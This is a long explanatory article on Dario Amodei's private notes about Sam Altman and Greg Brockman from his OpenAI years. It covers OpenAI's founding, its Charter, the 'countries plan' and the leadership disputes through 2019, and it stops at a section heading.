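# Dario Amodei's private notes on Sam Altman from his years at OpenAI

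## OpenAI and Dario Amodei's place in it, 2015 to 2020

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. From 2016 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and kept private notes there on two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the notes in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. Tech Brew quoted one line from them the day the article appeared: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The disputes behind that line were about who should run OpenAI and whether its leaders would keep promises they had made in its first years.

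### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

OpenAI grew largely out of a fear of Google, which owned DeepMind, then one of the leading AI laboratories. In May 2015 Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit.

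OpenAI launched publicly on December 11, 2015. OpenAI (2015), its founding announcement, described it as a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." OpenAI's reasoning was roughly that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, and that when it did, it might do enormous good, or enormous damage if people built or used it badly. The world would then need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and a company with shareholders would find that hard. Musk, Altman, Brockman and other funders pledged $1 billion but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

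Altman and Musk became co-chairs. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director and later chief scientist.

The nonprofit form also helped with hiring. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview with the two *New Yorker* reporters, Farrow described a pitch to researchers that OpenAI might not match Google's pay but could offer them a place among "the good guys". Marantz added that Sutskever had turned down $6 million a year at Google. Caution was part of the offer, and Altman's critics later complained that he had recruited people with that promise and then built something else. The wording of the launch announcement is a small piece of evidence about this promise. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted on launch day,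 in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's own page the phrase now ends at "as possible".

### Why the founders cared who would control AGI

The founders ultimately wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whoever controlled such a system might hold more power than any company or government has had. This problem remains even at a nonprofit, which has no shareholders but still needs somebody to decide what to do with the technology. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own it and use it "for the good of the world", with five people, including himself and Musk, deciding cases where the right use was not obvious. Musk agreed. By November the plan was a board of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders, whose consent the bylaws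 would require before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Either arrangement would depend heavily on the judgment and honesty of a few people.

By 2017, the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that year they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company to raise the money. According to the timeline and emails that OpenAI (2024) published in response to a lawsuit by Musk, he wanted majority equity, initial control and the post of chief executive. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship."

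They objected to Musk's terms even if his intentions were good. He had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but throughout the negotiation he had treated absolute control as essential. They feared that he would keep it when the time came, whatever he meant in 2017, and argued that the company's structure should therefore make a dictatorship impossible. Musk had apparently argued that their ability to quit was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company really on track to AGI would matter far more than any individual in it, and resigning would then do little to restrain him.

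In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman praised Altman as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk and said that his answers had often turned out to be deep and correct. But they wrote that they had not been able to trust his judgments fully "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that a system is trying to minimize, and they meant that they did not know what he wanted. They said that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

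OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it chose them to embarrass Musk. The passage on Altman doesn't serve that purpose, which makes it more credible. It was also written at the time of the events. By the autumn of 2017, two of Altman's co-founders, neither of them Amodei, had put doubts about his motives in writing. The passage doesn't prove that the doubts were justified, and both men went on working with him for years.

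Musk replied within ten minutes that the discussions were over. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and Altman took his place.

The worry persisted after that negotiation. Fortune (2025), drawing on an *Atlantic* article by Karen Hao, quoted Sutskever as saying in 2023 that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI." Altman has accepted part of this concern. In an April 2026 blog post reported by Euronews (2026), he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring.

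### The Amodeis and Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky is married to Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei, and was once Dario's roommate. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Dario's brother-in-law was therefore one of the directors who oversaw Altman during Dario's last years at OpenAI. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, which took the dangers of AI seriously early on. He has said that the board seat was part of a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where Daniela is president and chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

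Brockman belonged to this circle too. He and Daniela had become friends at Stripe, and in 2015 he had tried unsuccessfully to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team. In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* account that To Vima republished, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported that the Amodeis and Karnofsky lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco in 2016, and that Brockman visited regularly.

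One day in early 2016 Brockman, Dario and Karnofsky argued there about who should be told what was coming. Brockman thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to inform all 300 million Americans. Dario and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts to the public, and Dario thought it better to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that the other two did not want the public to know. Years later, Brockman saw the exchange as illustrating the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Hagey and Jin relied on interviews with employees and people close to the leaders a decade later, during a commercial feud, so the conversation may have gained some of its significance in the retelling.

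Brockman later recruited Daniela as well. According to ff.co's *Dario Amodei*, she joined in 2018 as an engineering manager, worked on recruiting, and at one point co-led the language-model project with the researcher Alec Radford. By the time she left, she was vice president of safety and policy.

### Dario Amodei's work and titles

Amodei came to AI from biology. According to his website, he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and did postdoctoral work at Stanford's medical school. He then worked on speech recognition at the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese company Baidu, and after that at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He had joined OpenAI by mid-2016, impressed by the people it had hired. Early on, he and Brockman stayed up late training AI agents to solve video games.

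Much of his work from then on concerned safety. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's biography, *Dario Amodei*, he led several teams working on long-term safety, including how to make AI systems more interpretable, so that researchers can tell what goes on inside them, and how to build human preferences into powerful future systems. Amodei calls himself a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training then pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.

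Amodei was research director when OpenAI turned to large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of existing text. In 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research, and Altman informed the board in an email that November. Amodei led the teams behind GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, and GPT-3, which followed in May 2020 and was the most powerful language model OpenAI had built. Soon after GPT-3, OpenAI released its first commercial product, a service that let outside developers use its models.

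Amodei was OpenAI's research director and then its vice president of research, but press reports give him other titles. Tech Brew called him OpenAI's "former safety lead", and others have called him its head of research. "Safety lead" describes part of his job, but the word "safety" was in his sister's title, not his, and some reports may have confused the two. "Head of research" is more accurate, though it leaves out Sutskever. When Amodei's departure became public on December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) described him as working with Sutskever "as co-leader in setting the direction for our research." The Stanford biography gives him sole credit for the overall direction. The notice deserves more weight here, since OpenAI wrote it at the time and had no reason to understate his role while thanking him. Altman's tribute in the same notice mentions four and a half years of contributions, which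 fits a start in mid-2016.

Credit for the language models is harder to divide. Dario led the effort, but Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT series, Daniela helped run the project, and the 2020 notice describes Dario as "collaborating with the team". GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not one man's inventions, and people at OpenAI were already arguing over the credit while Dario worked there.

### The Charter and the promise to help a rival

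In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a short statement of principles called the Charter. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that. The Charter also states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in another party's interest. Directors normally owe one to a company and its shareholders, and it is not obvious how humanity could sue to enforce one.

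The most unusual commitment, the merge-and-assist clause, commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building AGI first. The stated worry was a late race in which nobody has time for precautions. Two laboratories that are nearly level each have a reason to skip a safety test that would let the other get ahead. If one has promised in advance to drop out and help, the leader can run the test without losing its lead.

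It is less clear how much the promise would bind anyone. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and offered only a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." It named no one to estimate that chance or to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, so leaders who did not want to stop could always decide that the rival fell short. The Charter also required OpenAI to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI could follow both principles by trying to lead the field but giving way to a trustworthy project that got ahead. That would require the people in charge to be willing to give way, so this clause also depends on their character.

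Amodei cared about it a good deal. According to Tech Brew, his notes show him advocating for the clause, and Hagey and Jin reported that he was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast despite having contributed less to it. At least one of the men Amodei later wrote about had also professed the principle behind the clause, whoever drafted it. In an email to Musk on January 31, 2018, before the Charter came out, Brockman wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" and that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to build safe AGI.

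OpenAI still cited the commitment in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026, the month of the *New Yorker* article, leave it out. By then the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

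### Timeline

- December 2015: OpenAI launches as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Amodei has turned down an approach from Brockman.
- Mid-2016: Amodei joins OpenAI from Google.
- 2017: Karnofsky joins the board. In September the talks with Musk about a for-profit company collapse.
- February 2018: Musk resigns as co-chair.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter. Daniela Amodei joins the staff in the same year.
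- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit company, a subsidiary under the nonprofit's control in which investors' returns have a limit.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests in OpenAI.
- November 2019: Altman tells the board of Amodei's promotion to vice president of research.
- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3.
- December 29, 2020: OpenAI announces Amodei's departure.
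- 2021: The Amodeis and several former colleagues start Anthropic. Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board removes Altman as chief executive, and he returns within days.
- April 2026: *The New Yorker* publishes Farrow and Marantz's article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which reports on Amodei's notes.

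## What the notes are and what has been published of them

Farrow and Marantz quoted from the notes but did not publish them. Farrow said they had obtained more than 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's, "including extensive private notes". So Amodei's notes are only part of the material, and Farrow did not say how many pages they take up. Tech Brew went further than Farrow and described all 200 pages as notes that Amodei took.

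The notes seem to cover much of Amodei's time at OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz called a passage about Brockman an early note, and another passage describes a confrontation some months after Microsoft invested in the summer of 2019.

The reporters have not said who gave them the documents. Marantz said on the podcast *Offline* (transcript in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, 2026) that they had reviewed the memos Sutskever sent to OpenAI's board in 2023 and "lots of other notes" kept by Amodei and other employees. He also mentioned former employees who had left the field and did not work for a rival, and called them concerned citizens or whistleblowers. It is unclear whether he meant people who had kept notes or people who had passed on documents.

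It matters who supplied the papers because that person could also choose which ones to supply. If Amodei supplied them, the head of a rival company picked the evidence against OpenAI's chief executive. If a former colleague supplied them without his agreement, the selection might still be slanted, but not necessarily in Amodei's favor. The published passages are consistent with either possibility.

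Amodei and Anthropic do not appear to have commented publicly on the notes, but there is little reason to doubt that he wrote them. Altman and Brockman both responded to the magazine about incidents in the notes. In the answers it printed, they disputed what had happened or, in Altman's case, said he did not remember, but neither denied that Amodei wrote the notes.

In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the interviewer said that people in Silicon Valley had passed around Sutskever's memos before the article appeared, calling them "the Ilya memos", but did not discuss them. Farrow attributed their silence largely to cowardice because he thought most of them risked little by talking. The exchange concerned only Sutskever's memos, so it doesn't show how many people had seen Amodei's notes.

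### Amodei's habits as a memo writer

In August 2026 the technology news site The Information published a profile of Amodei by Cory Weinberg, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati. According to a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), Amodei often worked on memos in his San Francisco apartment while at OpenAI, using a computer with no connection to Wi-Fi or any outside network. He then printed them and handed copies to colleagues instead of sharing a Google document.

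The profile suggests that Amodei did this out of general caution rather than to hide his writing from his employer. He worried that foreign governments might break into OpenAI's systems and steal its research. In 2018 he began pressing the company to review papers before publication for "information hazards", knowledge that becomes dangerous because many people have it. Most of OpenAI shared its work openly within the company, but the teams he led made many of their code repositories and Slack channels private. He also told a colleague that he would not travel to China because he feared being kidnapped.

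The Information's sources described memos that Amodei wrote for colleagues to read, whereas *The New Yorker* described private notes. The two may overlap, but the profile doesn't establish that he wrote the notes on the same computer or gave anyone copies. If he did both, paper copies left his hands years ago, and several people could have supplied them. Outsiders would also find it harder to confirm when he wrote a given line, because a file on an offline machine leaves no editing history on a company's servers.

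Amodei still leads mainly through long essays and Slack messages, according to 凤凰网, and twice a month he opens a long document in front of all of Anthropic's staff and talks through AI, politics and war. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) observed in March that Amodei's long messages to employees almost never leak, so the public rarely sees his private writing. Heath could find only two that had leaked, one about courting investors in the Middle East and one about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He was struck by Amodei's "clear, abject disdain" for Altman in the second, which Amodei wrote after leaving OpenAI.

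### The published words

Most readers know the notes through a few short quotations, which the article often places beside later remarks, so the table separates the two. Farrow and Marantz reported both, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16* reproduced most of the passages that contain them.

| Published words | Where they come from | Context |
|---|---|---|
| "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" | Amodei's notes | His judgment of Altman |
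| "money and power" | Amodei's notes, reporting Brockman's speech | Brockman's answer when Amodei pressed him on his priorities; Brockman disputes it |
| "good authority" | Amodei's notes, reporting Altman's speech | Altman's grounds for accusing Dario and Daniela of plotting |
| "lost it" | Amodei's notes | Daniela's reaction to the accusation |
| "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" | Amodei's recollection | A term in the 2019 Microsoft deal |
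| "I didn't even say that" | A person briefed on the exchange | Altman's denial that he had made the accusation |
| "You just said that" | The same person | Daniela's reply |
| "political behavior" | Altman, answering the magazine | What he says he accused the Amodeis of |

The four quotations from the notes total fourteen words, five of which are Amodei's report of what another man said. That report is good evidence of what Amodei believed he had heard but weaker evidence of the exact wording, which matters a great deal when the phrase is "money and power". According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei "recalled" the conversation in his note, which means he wrote it down afterwards, though perhaps only a few hours later.

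The source of the line about the Charter is unclear because they used the same verb there, writing that Amodei "recalled" that 80 percent of it had just been betrayed, without mentioning the notes. He may have told them so in an interview years later, or they may have taken it from something he wrote. It is safer to treat the line as a later recollection, since a reader who takes it for a note would trust it as a record made in 2019.

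The word "coup" also needs care, because Altman may not have used it and Amodei may not have written it. In the passage that thezvi reproduced, the reporters put quotation marks around "good authority" but paraphrased the claim that the Amodeis had been plotting a coup. When Farrow retold the episode to WNYC Studios, he said that Altman had accused the siblings of being overly political and working against him, which is milder than the article's version and closer to what Altman says he told them.

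The other reported contents of the notes have only been paraphrased. Tech Brew, for instance, reports that the notes show Amodei advocating for the merge-and-assist clause, but does not quote him.

### How Farrow and Marantz worked

The two reporters spent about 18 months on the article and wrote that they had interviewed more than 100 people. Farrow told The Verge that the real number was "well over a hundred" and that they had decided to understate it. Many sources were wary of being quoted at first, but by the end people were making serious accusations openly.

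Altman cooperated with the reporters. Farrow said in the WNYC Studios interview that they had talked to him more than a dozen times, correcting David Remnick, the magazine's editor, who had said six. Farrow told The Verge that he spent many hours on the phone with Altman as the work was ending, and that he left some material out because Altman had made a fair argument against it or because it would have been sensational even if true. The reporters also spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life that his rivals were spreading, and reported that they had found no evidence for them.

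This is careful work, but the number of interviews is little help in judging any single note, because few of those 100 people could have been present when Amodei argued with Altman or Brockman. For these scenes, the reporters had to depend on the participants, people the participants had told, and whatever anyone had written down.

Critics of Altman have also found fault with the article's presentation. Thezvi, who thinks Altman obviously can't be trusted, judged the article mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. He thought the reporters could have cut some items and framed others less as a gotcha.

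### The absence of a smoking gun

In the Sutskever memos and the Amodei material, Farrow and Marantz found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). For example, Altman had purportedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and dissembled about safety requirements. Farrow and Marantz conceded that a reader might shrug at any one of these, and wrote that "neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun."

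Marantz told StationLM's listeners that an offense simple enough to fit in a tweet would have become public long ago. A chief executive who tells people what they want to hear has not obviously done anything that deserves dismissal, and Marantz thought the case against Altman emerged only when the incidents were put side by side. John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), thought the article reached no firm conclusion on whether Altman is generally honest, but he considered it unambiguous that Altman is not a man of great integrity.

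Many incidents can together be strong evidence of deception if the reports of them are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten incidents is twice as likely if a man habitually deceives people as if he is merely disorganized. Ten independent reports would together favor deception by a factor of about a thousand (2^10). But ten entries by the same unhappy colleague are not independent. If Amodei misjudged Altman's motives early on, he probably interpreted later incidents the same way, and the tenth entry would then add very little to the first.

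Amodei may also have left out promises that Altman kept, since people tend to write down the broken ones. Anyone who has run a company for several years would look bad in a list of only his contradictions, so a reader would need some idea of how often Altman was honest with people. Agreement from people who had different quarrels with Altman, or none, is therefore stronger evidence than further entries from Amodei.

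### What a private record can prove

The notes are valuable mainly because of their age. People who fall out with a colleague tend to remember the past as a series of warnings. When Amodei wrote the notes, he could not have known that OpenAI's board would fire Altman in 2023, or that ChatGPT would make the two men leaders of competing companies. If the notes really date from 2016 to 2020, he did not invent his complaints to suit that rivalry. The notes were also private, so he had less reason to be diplomatic or to perform for an audience.

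Amodei was not impartial, since he was a party to the disputes he described and some of them concerned his own authority. People in a conflict at work often keep notes because they expect to need them, and such notes are partly a case for the writer's side. His later rivalry with Altman can't have influenced the notes, but it could have influenced what he has said since, including anything he told the reporters.

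A record made at the time can also be wrong, or another record may contradict it. In one example from the article, Karnofsky, then a director, objected to the terms on which OpenAI was creating its capped-profit company. According to notes made at the time, whose author the passage does not identify, he voted against the plan. The official minutes record him as abstaining, and OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember an abstention. Farrow and Marantz suggest that someone changed the vote after a lawyer warned that a dissent might attract scrutiny. We can't tell which of the two records to believe from how soon after the event it was made.

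Selective quotation is a further problem, because a few words can change meaning out of context. The article quoted Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, as telling colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time." In posts that Daring Fireball reproduced, Graham answered that he remembered a conversation only about whether Y Combinator's partners were happy under Altman. Altman had said they were, and Graham had concluded that he was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake. Graham's version is also a recollection, and Gruber noted that he still did not call Altman trustworthy. But if Graham's version is right, a remark about one piece of bad information became a general charge of dishonesty.

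Amodei's best-known sentence, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," could have a similar history. Neither Tech Brew nor thezvi gives its date or the lines around it. If he wrote it in 2020, it was probably a considered judgment after years of working together. If he wrote it in 2017, he then spent three more years under Altman and accepted a promotion. He might also have written it after a bad meeting and changed his mind the next day.

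## Conflicting promises about who would lead, 2017 to 2019

Amodei's trouble with OpenAI's leadership seems to have begun with Brockman and Sutskever rather than Altman. Most of the evidence for these years comes from interviews and court testimony. None of the four published quotations from the notes is about the 2017 layoffs, the 2018 promises or Amodei's 2019 promotion. The closest is the disputed "money and power" note about Brockman, which suggests that Amodei had little trust in him.

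### The 2017 layoffs

In 2017, OpenAI had about 60 employees, and Universe, an early project to train AI agents to play games and use computers as people do, was going badly. Hagey and Jin reported in a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by To Vima, that Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the staff, which would be 6 to 12 people, lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

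Altman described the same events in May 2026 while testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Roth (2026) reported his testimony that Musk had required Brockman and Sutskever to rank the researchers by their accomplishments and "take a chainsaw through a bunch." In *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, Gold and Delouya reported that he also said the ranking had demotivated some key researchers and damaged the company's culture. Altman was defending himself against Musk and had an obvious reason to blame him, but the two accounts agree that Musk gave the order and that Brockman and Sutskever carried it out. Musk left a few months later, but Brockman and Sutskever stayed, and the staff continued to resent them.

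### The countries plan

In the fall of 2017 Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, evidently the Page Hedley whom *The New Yorker* later interviewed. Hedley gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race. He suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies with one another, then the companies with the US government, and eventually help create something like an international regime for advanced AI. Marantz, on StationLM, compared the assignment to writing a Baruch Plan for AI, a reference to the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

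Brockman proposed raising money by selling AGI itself to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, reasoning that selling to all of them would not upset the world order. The founders had concluded in 2017 that AGI would cost billions, and OpenAI had already been seeking support from the US government. That summer, according to the *New Yorker* passages that thezvi reproduced, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. Asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." Altman says he does not recall putting it exactly that way.

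Hagey and Jin reported that Amodei considered selling AGI to those powers, which include Russia and China, tantamount to treason, and that he thought about quitting. "Treason" is their paraphrase of his reaction, in an account based on interviews, so it shouldn't be quoted as a line from the notes.

*The New Yorker* gave a harsher version, in which OpenAI would play the world powers against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Staff called it the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". The governments would collectively be safest if none of them paid for a race to AGI, but each would have a reason to pay whatever the others did, either to avoid falling behind or to get ahead. OpenAI's income would then depend on the rivalry that Hedley had wanted it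 to calm.

Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* that Hedley summed up Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Hedley was aghast at the idea of selling such a technology to Vladimir Putin. A junior researcher who heard the plan at a company meeting thought it was insane.

OpenAI called this account "ridiculous". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes the company as saying that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about how to encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman says he was not serious, in thezvi's paraphrase. Marantz gave a fuller version on StationLM, in which Brockman says that nobody was ever going to auction AGI to evil powers and that he had something more collaborative in mind. Marantz had heard of a variant modeled on mutually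 assured destruction, in which every country would get an equivalent arsenal so that none dared to attack. On WNYC Studios' program he mentioned another defense, that the talk had been of giving the technology to governments, not selling it.

These answers don't fit together very well. If nobody meant the plan seriously, it hardly needs a benign interpretation, and giving AGI away would not have solved OpenAI's money problem. Brockman may have meant only that he was not serious about an auction, which would make his account fairly close to the one in Hagey and Jin. Selling to all the Security Council's nuclear powers at once is reckless, but it is different from selling to the highest bidder.

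There is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders entertained some version of the plan. Farrow and Marantz cited several people involved and documents from the time, and reported that executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. They did not say who wrote the documents, which could include Amodei's notes, though no published passage establishes this. Both critics quoted by name were close to Amodei. He had hired Hedley, and Clark now works at Anthropic. Marantz said he and Farrow had been wary of competitors using the press to attack OpenAI, but that basically everyone in the room agreed some version of the plan had come up. Before their article, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in an interview reported by Al-Sibai that he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan for a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. This is hearsay,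 and his sources may have been the same people who later talked to *The New Yorker*.

OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. The magazine says this happened "later that month", but Landymore writes that it took months. The shorter period fits better with Hagey and Jin, who say the idea was discussed only briefly. Hedley believed that Altman had always cared more about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers, though he was guessing at Altman's motives. If he was right, a threat to leave was an effective way to influence Altman. Within months, Amodei was negotiating with Altman over whether to stay.

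### Two promises in early 2018

Altman stepped in after Musk, OpenAI's dominant figure, left in February 2018. According to Hagey and Jin, he and Amodei met and agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever's leadership after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did.

Soon afterward, at a meeting about who would report to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei had not known this, and he felt it conflicted with what Altman had promised him.

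*The New Yorker* described Altman's arrangement with Brockman and Sutskever as a secret handshake deal, in which Altman would become chief executive in title and would resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman disputes that description and says he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman calls the pact informal and says Altman "unilaterally told us that he'd step down if we ever both asked". According to Brockman, he and Sutskever objected, but Altman insisted because it mattered to him. "It was purely altruistic," Brockman said.

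All three men confirm that the pact existed, making it one of the best-established facts in the dispute. The promise to Amodei has weaker support because it rests on Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources, who may include Amodei or people he told. Their account includes no response from Altman about the promise. He might remember agreeing to something narrower, such as that neither man would manage Amodei's teams.

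Taken literally, the promises are compatible. Altman could run OpenAI, give Brockman and Sutskever no authority over Amodei, and still resign if they both asked him to. Neither could remove him alone, and the pact did not make either of them his successor, because the board appointed the chief executive.

Amodei presumably wanted to keep two people he distrusted from having power over the organization, not just from holding certain job titles, and the ability to dismiss the chief executive is a great deal of power even if nobody uses it. If Altman had to settle a disagreement between Amodei and Brockman about a project, he would have a reason to favor Brockman, who was one of the two people who could remove him. Amodei could only resign, and he wouldn't have known that Altman had this reason. If Brockman and Sutskever ever did use the pact, Altman would no longer be there to keep his promise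 to Amodei, and they would be the obvious people to take over.

The promises conflicted in their purpose, if not in their wording, and Altman was the only person who certainly knew about both. The more serious charge is that he did not mention the pact when he persuaded Amodei to stay. It is hard to see how he could have thought it irrelevant, since the conversation was about how much power Brockman and Sutskever would have. But "secret" may be too strong, since Brockman himself brought up the pact in a meeting with Amodei present and may have assumed that Amodei already knew.

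Each promise also addressed a worry of the people who received it. In their September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever had expressed doubts about Altman's motives and fear of anyone gaining permanent control of AGI. Altman's offer to step down whenever they both asked was an almost ideal response. Amodei worried about Brockman and Sutskever, and Altman offered him protection from them. Altman may have been manipulating them, or he may have wanted everyone to be satisfied. The evidence on the two promises doesn't show which.

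The pact also caused trouble with OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to be the body that could remove the chief executive. According to *The New Yorker*, directors were alarmed when they later learned that Altman had in effect appointed a "shadow board" of his own. The pledge had no obvious means of enforcement, and thezvi remarked that everybody now knows what such an informal agreement is worth. The pact played no visible part in the 2023 firing. By then Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but he had also written a memo criticizing Brockman, so the two men were in no position to jointly ask Altman to step down.

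### The fight over the language project

The next dispute tested how much influence Brockman had. He wanted to join the new research on language models, but Amodei, the research director, wanted to keep him out of it entirely.

Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei to let him join the project. Daniela Amodei, who was leading it with Radford, told Brockman that he couldn't work on it. Altman then asked her whether there was any way to make it work, and she offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

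Dario Amodei took the argument to a staff meeting, where he listed many reasons for keeping Brockman off the project, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. In the end, Altman and Brockman reluctantly agreed that Brockman would stay off the project.

All of this comes from Hagey and Jin's interviews, and their account doesn't reflect especially well on Amodei. He may have been right that Brockman would disrupt the work, and a research director is entitled to decide who joins a research team. But he made Radford's private feelings part of a public case against one of the company's founders, and Radford suffered for it. Radford's research had made the project possible, so his wishes were a strong argument, which is probably why Amodei used them.

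Altman's conduct here is easier to defend than his promises. Letting Brockman contribute to a project would hardly have put him "in charge" of OpenAI, so Amodei had little basis for objecting on that ground. Altman pressed both Amodeis to let Brockman contribute, then gave way when both refused. If the pact gave Brockman leverage over Altman, it was not enough to win this argument. The siblings had leverage too, because Altman wanted Daniela to keep running the project and she was ready to give it up.

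### The promotion of November 2019

Amodei also felt that he got too little recognition, and he told people that Altman played down his role. In 2018, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, Brockman said that he and Altman were going to meet former president Barack Obama. Amodei was angry that nobody had told him.

The incident was small, but the slide shows that Brockman relied on Amodei's knowledge for a meeting with Obama to which Amodei was not invited. That would have been galling to Amodei, who already believed that others were representing his work in public. A person could care about AI safety and still be hurt at missing such a meeting, but the incident makes it harder to treat the conflict as purely a disagreement over principle.

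When Amodei asked for promotion to vice president of research in 2019, the terms addressed this grievance. Altman told the board in an email that November that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same public-relations treatment as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman also wrote that Amodei had agreed not to "denigrate" projects that he had no faith in but that colleagues wanted to pursue.

The email was written at the time, so it is a better source on the terms of the promotion than anyone's memory. But it is Altman's account. He chose the word "denigrate", and he was writing to directors who included Amodei's brother-in-law, Karnofsky. Amodei may have thought he was agreeing to something milder, such as letting other teams pursue their ideas in peace. Still, Altman would have had little reason to mention such a condition to the board unless he thought Amodei's criticism of colleagues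 had become a problem. Amodei's notes contain his complaints about others, and this email is one of the few documents from the same years that records a complaint about him.

The deal gave Amodei equal standing with Brockman and Sutskever, at least in publicity. It did not put him above them, though by Sutskever's account Amodei wanted to be.

### "Dario versus Greg, Ilya"

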